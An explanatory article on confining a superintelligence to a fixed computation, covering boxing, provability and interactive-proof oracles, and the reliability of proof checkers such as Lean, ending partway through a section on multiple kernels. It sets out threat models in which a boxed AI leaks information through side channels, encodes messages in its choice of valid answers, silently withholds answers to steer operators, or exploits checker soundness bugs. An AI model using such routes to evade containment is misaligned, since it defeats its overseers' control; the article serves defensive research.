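# Containing a superintelligence by restricting it to a fixed computation

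## What would it mean to confine a superintelligence to a fixed computation?

Confining a superintelligence to a fixed computation would mean deciding in advance what it will compute and letting out only the result. A superintelligence is a system far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Making sure that such a system shares its makers' aims has turned out to be hard, so some researchers have proposed confinement as a possible way to get useful results from one without trusting it, by giving it almost no way to act on the world.

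A provability oracle is an AI system that shows its operators only whether it has found a valid proof of a particular theorem. In one design, the operators write the theorem in a formal language and load it, along with the AI, into a sealed machine with no network connection, microphone or robot arm. The AI searches for a proof and passes whatever it finds to a much simpler program, the checker, which goes through the proof line by line. If every line follows from the rules of logic and the chosen axioms, a lamp lights on the outside of the machine. Nobody ever reads the proof. A lit lamp means that the theorem has a proof, while a dark one means only that the machine did not produce one in the time allowed.

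This setup is appealing because the AI cannot change which theorems follow from which axioms. If the checker works, even an AI trying to deceive its operators could not light the lamp for an unprovable statement.

### The vocabulary of confinement

Boxing means running an AI with very few channels through which it can affect the outside world. The sealed room is an example. Arbital's *Boxed AI*, an article on a website that explains mathematics and AI alignment, uses the word "allegedly" twice in its opening definition, which fairly reflects the field's doubts about the technique.

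An oracle is an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. The term describes the system's job, while boxing describes its surroundings, so an oracle can be poorly boxed, for example if it browses the internet while preparing its answers. A well-boxed AI also need not be an oracle, since its makers might only want to watch it.

The usual software tool for confinement is a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can read or change. Web browsers run the code of web pages in a sandbox so that a page cannot read the files on a visitor's disk.

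A program is deterministic if it always gives the same output for the same input. Much ordinary software is not deterministic. A program that reads the clock, draws random numbers or fetches something over a network can behave differently on every run. So can a program that splits a long sum among several processors, because computers round off decimal numbers and the order of the additions may slightly change the total. Sandboxing alone does not make a program deterministic, since code in a sandboxed web page can usually still read a clock. The researcher David Dalrymple, in *Side channels input versus output* (2022), therefore argues for a sandbox without clocks, networking, randomness or any other source of variation, and warns that off-the-shelf products do not provide one.

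A side channel is an unintended route for information. Anderson's *Side Channels*, a chapter of a textbook on computer security, reserves the term for accidental leaks and calls a deliberate leak a covert channel. That distinction is hard to maintain when the confined program may be cleverer than its builders, because it might deliberately use a leak they left by accident. The direction of the leak matters more here. An outward side channel carries information out of the computation, as when the radio noise from a chip varies with the chip's work. An inward side channel carries information to the computation, as when a program notices an irregularity in how it runs and infers what sort of hardware it is on.

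### A fixed program and a predetermined answer

The phrase "fixed computation" can refer to two different properties, and the literature often runs them together.

One requirement is that the program be fixed. Its developers settle the code and inputs before it runs, nothing alters either during the run, and the machine executes the program deterministically, so anyone who repeats the run gets the same output. The program can still be as large as any neural network, it can search, plan and learn as it runs, and nobody needs to know its output in advance. For example, programs have reached superhuman strength at the board game Go by playing against themselves. Dalrymple offers this kind of self-play as a model case of training on inputs that contain no facts about human psychology or biology.

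The other is a property of the answer. An answer is predetermined when the question allows only one acceptable output, which leaves the system no choice. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave an early statement of this idea in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010), where he considered problems with "a unique and verifiably correct answer". People could put such a problem to a hostile AI and look at the output only if it passed the verification. Christiano pointed out that if a problem has several solutions, the AI gains some influence over its users by choosing which one to give them. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* (2022), a LessWrong post, bases its whole design on this condition. The system it describes outputs either information that the question has already determined or nothing.

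A program can be fixed even when the question it answers doesn't determine its output. Suppose someone asks a deterministic program for a factor of 91 other than 1 and 91, and it prints 13. It will print 13 every time, so rerunning it will reveal nothing suspicious. But 7 would also have been correct, and something in the code selected 13. If the programmer had agreed with a friend beforehand that 7 would mean yes and 13 would mean no, the programmer could use the program's answer to send the friend a message.

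If the question is instead to find the smallest factor of 91 above 1, the only correct answer is 7. The program might try numbers at random, read the clock and download a table of primes along the way, so each run would take a different path. This time the question determines the correct answer, but it does not fix what the program does to find it, and with a network connection the program could do almost anything while it works.

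The choice between 7 and 13 carries one bit, the information in a single yes or no. A proof can carry far more, because anyone who has one proof of a theorem can make others by adding needless steps or reordering the argument. In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), Christiano imagined an AI that supplies a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis, then a famous open problem about prime numbers, with a threat to the reader encoded in it. A proof checker would accept every line. (Christiano later withdrew the post's larger scheme after commenters faulted its argument about the AI's incentives, but the point about proofs does not depend on that argument.) So even when a machine has confirmed that an answer is correct, the AI may have chosen much of its content.

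Rewording the question can sometimes remove the choice, as "smallest" did for the factors of 91. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* suggests asking for the shortest acceptable solution and breaking ties by alphabetical order, so at most one output can satisfy the request.

Not all work on checked answers aims at predetermined ones. In *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026) propose that an AI system return each answer with a machine-checkable proof, because users of language models often cannot tell whether a result is right when the reasoning behind it is opaque and may be beyond human comprehension. A proof helps with that, but if a question has several correct answers, the system can still choose which one the user receives.

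Confusing the two properties tends to make boxing look easier than it is. Dalrymple argues that if a machine computes a deterministic function correctly, the result cannot depend on facts about the room where the machine stands, so nothing inside the function can learn those facts. In the same post, Dalrymple grants that the output may go on to influence human minds, with effects "hard to avoid or even notice". Others have drawn broader conclusions. One commenter under the post suggested that such precautions make it impossible for an AI to break out of its box. *I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy*, another forum post, makes Dalrymple's recipe the main part of a general case for boxing, and adds a separate argument that the few bits left over are too few to break the sandbox. Whether or not that second argument holds, determinism alone does not limit how an answer affects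 the person who reads it.

The opposite mistake is also possible. An operator can make sure that the lamp can only report a real proof without learning anything about what else the machine does while it searches.

The sealed machine comes close to having both properties, with two gaps. First, even when a theorem has a proof, the lamp lights only if the AI supplies one, and nobody outside can tell whether an AI that didn't supply a proof failed to find one or withheld it. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* counts this as a remaining and potentially fatal degree of freedom. The second gap appears when the operators use the machine more than once. Each run may be a fixed program, but if people pick the next theorem after seeing the last result, their reactions become an input to the whole series that nobody fixed in advance.

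### From oracles to narrower designs

The philosopher Nick Bostrom was the first to suggest the name "oracle", according to LessWrong's *Oracle AI*. The idea behind the name, that a machine that only answers questions must be safer than one that acts, comes up regularly in discussions of AI risk.

In 2010 another philosopher, David Chalmers, distinguished internal constraints on an AI, which concern its own make-up and above all its values, from external constraints, which concern its relations with people. As an external constraint, he suggested creating AI systems inside a more ambitious kind of box, a simulated world from which nothing could leak. People would study the systems there and decide whether they were benign before giving them any access to the real world.

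Chalmers then argued that a perfectly leakproof simulated world is either impossible or pointless. To be useful or interesting, an AI must have some effect on people. They must at least observe it, and whatever they observe has already leaked. They can also open the box, and an AI that understood them well enough could behave in a way that led them to do so. (Chalmers cited informal experiments in which one person plays the AI and tries to talk another into letting it out.) The builders must therefore restrict what gets in as well as what gets out. They should not converse with the systems or give them human texts, and they should keep the simulated world free of quirks that hint at a designer. Chalmers thought a superintelligence that wanted to escape would almost certainly do so even then, but still recommended simulated worlds for the earlier, weaker systems, so that people could observe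 them for a while before they had any control over our world.

This argument shows that a useful box must leak something, but not how much. People who watch a simulated world take in an enormous amount of information, and its inhabitants can shape much of it. The lamp on the sealed machine gives its operators either one yes or no signal, and the theorem limits when a yes is possible. Both are leaks in Chalmers's sense, and the case for a fixed computation depends on the lamp's leak being too small, and too far outside the AI's control, to do harm.

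*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012), published in *Minds and Machines*, was the first long treatment of oracles in a peer-reviewed journal. It defines an oracle as an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. It reviews ways to control one, including physical isolation, restrictions on which questions people may ask, and "utility indifference", which means designing an AI's goals so that they are met equally well whether or not a given event happens. It also considers the risk that an oracle will manipulate the people who talk to it. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

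An oracle of that general sort can still choose its words. The designs with predetermined answers keep the question-and-answer format but try to remove that choice, which severely limits what people can ask. Arbital similarly describes the central difficulty of boxing as finding a channel that the AI cannot use to manipulate its operators but that still carries information important enough to change the course of events.

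### Four claims the proposal needs

For the sealed machine to be safe in the way its supporters hope, four things have to be true.

1. The world does not leak in. The system learns nothing about its hardware, its operators or their surroundings beyond what they chose to put in its inputs.
2. The computation does not leak out. The system affects nothing outside except through its answer, despite the heat and electromagnetic radiation that, as Christiano noted, computation gives off.
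3. The answer does no harm. This has to hold for what the answer tells people, for the moment at which it arrives, and for the cases in which no answer comes.
4. The system has no reason to interfere with the arrangement, or else no means of doing so.

A fixed program mainly supports the claim that nothing from the outside world leaks into the computation. A predetermined answer mainly supports the claim that the answer does no harm, and only if the checker is sound. Neither does much to stop the computation from leaking out, since a deterministic machine that prints the one correct answer still gives off heat. The published proposals differ in how they treat the system's reasons and means for causing harm. Christiano's box is for an AI that would probably destroy the world if it could, and the design relies on taking away the means. Arbital's account of boxing includes giving the AI preferences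 under which it has no incentive to leave the box or manipulate anyone outside it.

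## How would a system that releases only checked answers work?

Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, develops the idea of a provability oracle through a dialogue between two invented characters, Alice and Bob. The later part of the dialogue is only in note form. Alice thinks that an AI built only to answer questions must be fairly safe. Bob keeps finding ways for it to do harm, and each time Alice adds another restriction.

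### How the dialogue arrives at one bit

Alice starts by relying on the AI's goals. Bob replies that its safety then depends on how well its builders can give it a stable goal of only answering questions, which is hard to define formally. Alice then imagines the computer in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with no robot arms and a single radio link for sending back answers. Bob points out that the chamber also emits other radio waves, which depend on the flow of electrons in the computer's transistors. So Alice runs the AI inside three layers of simulation and tells it nothing about the layers or the hardware underneath. She doubts that it could then work out how anything it controls affects the radio waves.

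Bob says the AI could still use the answers themselves to manipulate whoever reads them. Alice proposes not telling it about humans, but Bob thinks it could deduce a lot from its own code. She then limits the answers to a few bits. Bob objects that the AI could still choose when to answer, so Alice takes control of the timing as well.

Bob asks what anyone could do with a few bits. Alice would ask the AI which of two policies is better for getting the world out of its trouble with AI. But nobody can check the reply, and Bob doesn't see why she should trust it. Alice replies that the AI can't coordinate with AIs that don't exist yet. Bob insists that it can, and that any answer it gives might steer the future towards a hostile AI.

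So far, Alice has mostly shrunk the output. The policy question shows why that isn't enough, since one bit can do a lot of damage if the AI picks it and the question is important. Her last proposal therefore restricts what the bit can mean. The AI may only offer proofs of theorems that people chose beforehand, using the axioms of Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, a standard list of assumptions about sets from which mathematicians can derive nearly all of ordinary mathematics. This is the sealed machine with the lamp, with one added precaution. After the checker outputs its 1 or 0, thermite, a mixture that burns hot enough to melt steel, destroys the checker and the proof inside it.

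Bob agrees that this might actually work, though he immediately calls it useless.

The thermite keeps people from reading a proof that the AI may have chosen for its effect on them. The rule that people choose the theorem matters just as much. Near the end of the dialogue, Alice asks whether the AI could suggest theorems too, for instance by outlining a new kind of AI and proving something about it. Bob refuses because that would again give the AI a rich output channel and many ways to influence how people build later systems.

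Alice's example of a theorem was the Riemann hypothesis. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, an employee of the AI company Anthropic, worked with the company's model Claude and released a proof of it that is 17 million lines long, written in Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check. This case resembles Alice's machine. There is no version of the proof for people to read. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at one passed 250,000 pages and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

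Mathematicians accept the result because software checkers verified the proof. The formal statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it. According to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement, and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists each checker's result. One of the independent checkers verified the whole proof in under half an hour.

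So people now know that the hypothesis is true in much the way Alice's operators would have known it, because a checker accepted a proof of a theorem fixed in advance. Alice would have destroyed the proof, but this one is public, so anyone can search it for ideas, and it could in principle contain whatever else its author chose to put there.

### Certificates, and why a "no" is harder than a "yes"

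A proof is one example of a certificate, which is data that lets a checker confirm an answer quickly. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI*, the 2022 post whose design rests on predetermined answers, extends the provability oracle to all yes-or-no questions with such certificates, a class that computer scientists call NP. A question belongs to NP if every yes answer has a certificate that a checker can verify in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's size. The definition doesn't limit how long it takes to find the certificate.

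The standard example is satisfiability, or SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values makes a logic formula true. Take this one, with three variables:

(x or y) and (not x or not y) and (y or z)

If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, and the values are listed in the order x, y, z, then 010 is a certificate, because each of the three brackets contains something true when only y is true. This certificate is quick to check and also easy to find, since there are only eight combinations to try. A formula with 300 variables, though, has more combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe.

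Provability needs a small adjustment to fit the definition of NP. A proof can be much longer than its theorem, so checking it may take far more time than the theorem's length would suggest. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, takes about one line to state, but a proof of it could take 17 million. The question that belongs to NP is whether a theorem has a proof of at most a given length, with the checker's time measured against that length.

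A comment on the Arbital page says that the provability box is equivalent to a good SAT solver "up to a constant factor". SAT solvers are ordinary programs that look for values that make a logical formula true, and engineers use them for jobs such as checking chip designs. The two are equivalent because a proof checker is a program, and a logical formula can describe a program's run. One can write a large formula whose variables represent the symbols of a possible proof and the steps of the checker, and which can be satisfied exactly when the checker would accept some proof of the permitted length. A machine that solves such formulas can therefore decide whether such a proof exists. The commenter preferred to describe the box as a SAT solver because SAT solvers are more familiar and closer to practice. Another comment replied that many readers find it easier to imagine using the knowledge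 that a theorem is true without seeing the proof. Describing the provability oracle as a SAT solver of superhuman ability, whose solutions nobody may look at, makes little difference to the design but makes it less mysterious.

*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* calls the general version an NP-Oracle. It has the same two limits as the sealed machine. If the checker outputs nothing, the answer could still be yes, and people can't safely read the certificate behind a yes because the AI may have chosen it from several valid ones. The formula above has three (010, 011 and 101).

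One satisfying combination proves that a formula is satisfiable, but proving that a formula is unsatisfiable requires ruling out every combination, either by checking each one or by finding an argument that covers them all. A method called resolution can produce such an argument. A program takes two brackets that the formula requires, one containing x and the other "not x", and combines what is left of them into a new bracket that must also hold. If it eventually derives an empty bracket, which nothing can make true, the formula is unsatisfiable, and the list of steps is a certificate for "no".

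These certificates can be far too large to check, though. *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT* (Czerner, Esparza and colleagues, 2024) mentions extreme cases of hundreds of tebibytes (a tebibyte is about a trillion bytes). A better format might shrink some of them, but no format can keep every certificate of unsatisfiability to polynomial size unless NP equals coNP, the class of questions whose "no" answers have short certificates. Most computer scientists believe the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

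### A checker that asks random questions

An interactive proof avoids this obstacle by replacing the written certificate with a series of questions and replies. The checker questions the AI and decides from its replies whether to accept the claim. In this literature, the AI is the prover and the checker is the verifier.

Questioning the AI doesn't let a deterministic checker verify any more than it could from a written certificate. The AI can work out every question in advance and write down the complete exchange, which is then an ordinary certificate. The textbook draft *Computational Complexity* (Arora and Barak, 2007) uses this argument to show that deterministic checkers never get beyond NP, however long the exchange is. To get beyond NP, the checker has to ask questions that the AI can't predict.

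In the first example, Marla claims that she can taste the difference between Coke and Pepsi. While her back is turned, Arthur pours one into each of two unmarked cups, tossing a coin to decide which goes on the left. She tastes both and names them, and they repeat this 50 times. If Marla can't tell the drinks apart, her chance of getting all 50 right is less than one in a quadrillion. A perfect score therefore convinces Arthur that she can, but he learns nothing about how she does it.

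The same method can confirm a negative mathematical claim, such as that two networks of points and links are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. If they were the same, the relabelling would be a certificate, but no short certificate that they differ was known when Arora and Barak wrote. The checker instead picks one of the two networks at random, shuffles its labels and asks the AI which network it picked. If the networks are different, a capable AI can always answer correctly. If they are the same, the shuffled copy could have come from either, so the AI can only guess, and its chance of guessing right in twenty rounds is less than one in a million.

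Greater intelligence doesn't improve those odds, because the guarantee covers every strategy the AI might follow, including ones nobody has thought of. This is why interactive proofs appeal to people who want to use an AI they don't trust. The guarantee holds only if the AI can't see the checker's coin toss. The 2022 post assumes that the randomness can stay private, and Arora and Barak describe a general way to convert such protocols into ones where the checker reveals its random choices as it goes.

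For logic formulas, the checker turns logic into arithmetic. "Not x" becomes 1 − x, "and" becomes multiplication, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). The three-variable formula turns into

P(x, y, z) = [1 − (1 − x)(1 − y)] · [1 − xy] · [1 − (1 − y)(1 − z)]

which equals 1 for each combination that satisfies the formula and 0 for each one that doesn't. Adding up P over all eight combinations therefore counts the solutions, and the total is 3. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by some large prime number p, which keeps the numbers to a manageable size.

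Now suppose a dishonest AI insists that the formula has no solutions, so that the total is 0. In a protocol called sumcheck, the checker proceeds one variable at a time:

- It asks for the total over y and z only, written as an expression in x. The true expression is 2 − x, since there are two solutions with x = 0 and one with x = 1. The AI can't send that, because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 3. It has to send something false whose two values add up to 0, such as the constant 0.
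- The checker picks a random number for x, say 5. The true expression gives 2 − 5 = −3, while the AI's gives 0. The AI is now committed to a new false claim, that the rest of the sum comes to 0 when x is 5.
- They do the same with y, then with z. At the end no variables remain, and the checker puts its three random numbers into P, works out the value for itself and compares.

A truth value of 5 has no logical meaning, but using such values helps the checker catch lies, because two different expressions of this kind, in which no variable appears to a power above the third, can agree at no more than three points. A lie survives a round only if the checker happens to pick one of those points. Over three rounds, the AI's chance of avoiding detection is at most 9/p, which is less than one in a hundred million if p is around a billion. If the formula had no solutions, an honest AI could answer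 every question correctly and the checker would accept. With 300 variables, the checker needs 300 short rounds, whereas a table of all the combinations would be far too large to work through.

Researchers extended this method around 1990 to a much larger class, PSPACE, which contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes NP, because a program can try candidate certificates one after another and reuse the same memory. The same search can confirm a "no" answer, so PSPACE includes those problems too. It also includes many questions about perfect play in games, such as whether there is a move such that, for every reply, there is a further move, and so on. In the arithmetic version, "for some" becomes a sum and "for every" becomes a product. The products make the expressions grow, so the protocol needs extra steps to keep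 them small. Adi Shamir completed the proof of the resulting theorem, IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems for which a randomising checker with polynomial time can confirm a "yes" answer by questioning a single prover of unlimited power. The theorem also implies that no problem outside PSPACE has a protocol of this kind.

The post builds its IP-Oracle on this theorem. The AI and the checker hold their whole conversation inside the box, and only the verdict comes out. This lets people get a confirmed "no" as well as a confirmed "yes", but they get neither if the AI is unable or unwilling to do its part.

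Because the questions are random, two runs can follow different paths, so the system as a whole is no longer deterministic. Its safety relies instead on the answer being predetermined, which holds only with very high probability. *Making IP = PSPACE Practical* (Couillard, Czerner and colleagues, 2023) reports a chance of error of at most one in ten billion in its experiments, and running the check twice squares that figure. This risk seems small, and a hardware fault or a bug in the checker is a more realistic worry.

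The more serious restriction is on which questions people can ask. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains that the classical results assume a computation with a precise mathematical definition. They don't carry over when the computation has to consult something whose inner workings the checker can't see, such as a person's judgement or the contents of the web. Earlier work had shown that no interactive proof can cover all such computations, because a result may depend on every consultation being right, and the checker would then have to repeat them all. The paper shows that interactive proofs still work when a small share of wrong replies wouldn't change the result, so that spot checks are enough, or when the outside source has a simple algebraic structure. Alice's question about the better of two policies doesn't obviously fit either case, and the way she phrases it, it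 certainly isn't a PSPACE problem.

### Recovering a full answer without giving the AI a choice

The 2022 post's author says that people can extract a complete answer from an IP-Oracle by asking a series of narrower yes-or-no questions. A reader had complained that a yes only proves that some design exists, when people want the design itself. The author replied that this describes the NP-Oracle.

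To leave the AI no choice, these questions aim at the post's one permitted answer, the alphabetically first of the shortest certificates. All the certificates of the three-variable formula have three digits, so only the alphabetical rule matters. Counting 0 as coming before 1, the first certificate is 010, and the operators can find it in three questions:

| Question to the oracle | Confirmed answer | What the operators now know |
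|---|---|---|
| Does any solution start with 0? | Yes | The first digit is 0 |
| Does any solution start with 00? | No | The answer starts with 01 |
| Does any solution start with 010? | Yes | The answer is 010 |

They keep the 0 after each yes and change it to a 1 after each no, then move to the next digit. The AI may have found 011 or 101 first, but it cannot pass either off as the answer.

This depends on the second reply being a proven "no". Suppose the operators had only an NP-Oracle and treated silence as a no. An AI that preferred 101 could stay silent at the first question, although 010 and 011 both start with 0. The operators would conclude that the first digit was 1. The AI would confirm that a solution starts with 10 and stay silent, truthfully this time, when they asked about 100, and they would write down 101. That is a perfectly valid solution, and the AI chose it. With interactive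 proofs the same silence would leave the operators without an answer instead of with one of the AI's choosing. (What an AI might gain by refusing is a separate problem.)

A commenter on Arbital described a simpler form of the idea. If the AI always does its best to answer, people can ask whether there is a solution that starts with 1, and then whether there is one that starts with 0. The commenter thought an AI that sometimes declines to answer could still cause trouble. The post goes further by dropping the assumption that the AI acts in good faith, at least for the content of its answers.

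Proofs and designs vary in length, so the operators first have to find the length of the shortest certificate. They can ask whether there is a certificate shorter than some number of binary digits, and halve the range of possible lengths after each answer. Twenty questions are enough to find any length up to a million digits. After that they need about one question for each digit, so a certificate a million digits long takes roughly a million more conversations between the AI and the checker.

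The post also gives a reason to think the checker can handle all these questions. A program could test every possible certificate, shortest first and alphabetically within each length, and stop at the first that works. This might take a very long time, but it needs little memory because the program can erase each failed certificate before trying the next. If certificates have at most polynomial length, finding the alphabetically first of the shortest valid ones is therefore a PSPACE task, and the theorem applies.

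The post acknowledges that an algorithm found this way could still be unsafe for the usual reasons, even though the AI could not choose which algorithm came out. Removing that choice also makes the AI's task much harder in general. Instead of just finding a proof that works, the AI has to find the first shortest proof and prove to the checker that no shorter one exists and that none of the same length comes earlier.

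### How much work this demands of the AI

The post's author admits not knowing how much extra work an interactive proof would require of the AI, on top of solving the problem. If it is too much even for a very advanced system, the author writes, the method might be useless, or might just handicap a team that was trying to be careful. The theorem implies that the AI can compute its replies with polynomial memory, which the post describes as "not much of an upper limit".

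To prove through sumcheck that a formula has no solutions, the AI has to supply totals over enormous numbers of combinations, so it must in effect count solutions rather than just decide whether any exist. Arora and Barak call it a curious feature of many known protocols that the prover has to do more powerful computation than the question itself requires. Whether a weaker prover could prove that a formula has no solutions was an open problem when they wrote.

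Couillard and colleagues have since reduced the computation the prover needs. Their aim was to let someone with a laptop check the work of a SAT solver running on a powerful server, and they weren't considering hostile superintelligence. They observed that the provers in the classical protocols go through every combination of values, even when a good solver would have settled the question quickly. So they designed a protocol around binary decision diagrams, which store a formula's truth table in compressed form. The prover's extra work grew only in proportion to the work of solving the problem, and the checker's running time was negligible.

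Most modern SAT solvers don't use these diagrams, however. The 2024 protocol by Czerner and colleagues works with a simplified version of the Davis-Putnam procedure, a resolution method from the 1960s. The protocol again adds modest overhead, but current solvers are several orders of magnitude faster than Davis-Putnam, so Czerner and colleagues see no practical use for it yet.

The newest protocol, presented in *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (Czerner, Krauss and colleagues, 2026), comes closest to current practice and can certify any resolution proof of unsatisfiability. On test formulas with up to 250 variables, the provers did about 150 times the work of an ordinary SAT solver, while the checker ran several orders of magnitude faster than a conventional proof checker. That is a lot of extra work for the provers, but far less than trying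 every combination, and a team with enough computing power could probably manage it.

This protocol needs two provers, which must not exchange information while the checker questions them. One prover is enough only if the checker can trust it to answer certain questions without regard to what it has already heard. The checker can't verify either condition, so the paper warns that protocols of this type protect against mistakes but are unsuitable "when *security* is needed". The protocol is therefore fine for a buggy SAT solver but not for a boxed superintelligence, because the operators would still have to solve the confinement problem to stop two untrusted systems from communicating.

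## Can the checker be trusted?

The designs described so far require people to trust the checker instead of the AI. Trusting the checker seems easier to justify, because it can be a fairly small program that people can read, unlike a superintelligence. But if the checker accepts even one kind of false proof that the AI can find, the AI decides whether the lamp lights, and the operators are back to acting on a bit that the AI picked rather than on a mathematical fact.

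Four things have to be right for the lamp to mean what the operators think it means:

- The logic must not lead to contradictions.
- The checker's code must apply the rules of that logic correctly.
- The compiler, memory management, arithmetic routines and chips underneath must run the code as written.
- The formal statement loaded into the machine must express the question that people wanted to ask.

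*Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) is an early account of this problem. It treats computer algebra systems, which scientists use to solve equations and work out integrals, as primitive oracles for mathematics, and points out that they make mistakes. If a user asks for the integral of xⁿ, the program may return xⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1). This formula divides by zero when n = −1, where the correct answer is ln x. A program can also make a mistake by simplifying an equation before solving it. In (x − 1)²/(x − 1) = 0, cancelling leaves x − 1 = 0, so the program reports the solution x = 1, although the original fraction is undefined there.

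A physicist can usually spot such a slip. Sarma and Hay were more worried about a superintelligent AI that contained such a system, since it might use the flaws to give people answers that are hard to verify and that serve some plan of its own. They wanted researchers to connect computer algebra to theorem provers, which derive every step from axioms. Together, the algebra program Maple and the theorem prover Isabelle proved that n⁵ ≤ 5ⁿ for every whole number n from 5 upwards, which neither could do alone. But the result is then only as reliable as Maple. Rebuilding the algebra inside the prover would fix that, but it would mean redoing hundreds of person-years of work. Sarma and Hay also suggested an easier way to gain confidence in a result, which is to have two separately developed systems verify it.

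### How Lean checks a proof

In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), Thomas Hales, the mathematician who proved the Kepler conjecture about packing spheres, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. He notes that this generally takes so many steps that a computer does the checking. Lean is a proof assistant, a program for writing and checking such proofs. Its users write in a fairly readable language, with commands that tell Lean to simplify an expression or try a standard method. Lean's front end expands these commands into a complete proof with every step spelled out, then passes it to a small core called the kernel, which accepts or rejects it.

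The kernel treats a statement as a type and a proof as a program of that type. In ordinary programming, a type is a kind of data, such as a whole number or a piece of text. In Lean, "A and B" is the type of pairs that contain a proof of A followed by a proof of B. To prove "if A and B, then B and A", one writes a program that takes such a pair and returns it with its two parts swapped. The kernel works out from the code, without testing examples, that the output will always have the type "B and A". If the program returned the pair unswapped, the types would not match and the kernel would reject it. The same principle applies to Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which runs to 13 million lines.

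The kernel also does some calculating. To accept 2 + 2 = 4, it evaluates both sides and compares them.

In this arrangement, the commands, the search programs and any AI that helps can all be buggy or dishonest, because they only produce candidate proofs for the kernel to check. The kernel has to be sound, meaning it never accepts a proof of something that doesn't follow from the axioms. A single soundness error can be enough to prove anything, because in ordinary logic every statement follows from a contradiction.

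Until recently, Lean's record was very good. Its designers wanted a simpler kernel than that of Coq, an older proof assistant in which people periodically found soundness errors. According to *Lean4Lean* (2024), nobody reported a soundness error in the kernel of any release of Lean 3. Mario Carneiro had also proved that Lean's logic is consistent, provided that a suitable version of set theory is. This makes the logic the best supported of the four requirements. Set theory could still turn out to contain a contradiction, but that would be a problem for mathematics as a whole, not only for this scheme.

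### The kernel errors of 2026

On 22 July 2026 the developers of Lean released Lean 4.32.1 (2026) to fix a soundness error in the kernel of Lean 4, the current version. Patrick Hulin had found the error with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program could have used it to make the kernel accept any theorem, but only by running in the same process as the kernel, where it already had cruder ways to cheat. The developers recommend checking possibly dishonest proofs with a separate tool called comparator, and the error did not affect that method.

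On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture, which nobody had settled, says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. The disproof was invalid, but Lean accepted it because of an error in Lean's kernel.

de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, gives the developers' account. (Leonardo de Moura created Lean.) On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. The developers pushed a fix one hour later and released Lean 4.32.2 the same day. De Moura classed the fault as a mistake in the implementation, with no hole in the underlying theory. In other words, Lean's logic was fine and its code was not.

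The notes for Lean 4.33.0 (2026), released on 10 August, list several further soundness fixes, including one for another error that could get past comparator. By 21 August Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used the company's internal models to find three more ways to prove a contradiction, two through the kernel and one through the software that manages its memory. The developers fixed all three in Lean 4.33.1 (2026).

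Selsam's three errors require a deliberately constructed input. The developers therefore wrote in the notes for Lean 4.34.0 (2026) that the errors matter for proofs from an untrusted source, not for people who only check their own work. A boxed superintelligence is about as untrusted as a source can be, and it would presumably be better at finding such errors than the models of 2026, which found several within weeks.

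The same events also give some reason for hope. Developers can remove any error that a model finds in public before anyone builds the sealed machine, and they fixed these ones quickly. But fast repairs would help Alice in Arbital's dialogue less than they help ordinary users, who can recheck any proof they kept with a corrected kernel. Alice's design burns the proof with thermite, so if someone found an error a month later, nobody could find out whether the AI had exploited that error.

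### The software under the kernel

A kernel with perfect code can still give a wrong verdict if the software it depends on fails. Lean uses an outside library, GMP, for arithmetic on large numbers. In August Lean's developers began to require a newer version of GMP because faults in older ones could, in rare cases, make Lean accept incorrect results. Selsam's memory error was also in software the kernel depends on, in this case Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses.

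Errors at this level can undermine a program even after someone has proved it correct. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes tested a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression program, on large numbers of unusual inputs. The tests exposed a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, meaning that code could write outside the memory set aside for it. For a sealed machine, memory errors are worse than errors in the kernel's logic, which give the AI a false verdict. In ordinary software, a memory error sometimes lets a hostile input take over the program that reads it.

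Users can also end up trusting more software than they intended. In September the security company Trail of Bits showed Lean apparently accepting a very short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) attributes this to a mismatch between the logical definition of a text-handling function and its compiled version. The company found the mismatch while using GPT-5.6. The kernel was not at fault. The proof used an option that lets Lean take the results of compiled code as true, so the user also had to trust the compiler. Lean's list of the proof's assumptions showed this, but nobody would be there to read the list on the sealed machine, so the checker would have to refuse such options automatically.

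### Would several checkers be enough?

The main defence against all this, which Sarma and Hay suggested, is to check each proof with several independently written kernels. Lean can export a complete proof to a file, so other people can write their own kernels to check it. In March 2026 de Moura argued that a false proof would then be accepted only if every checker had the same error.

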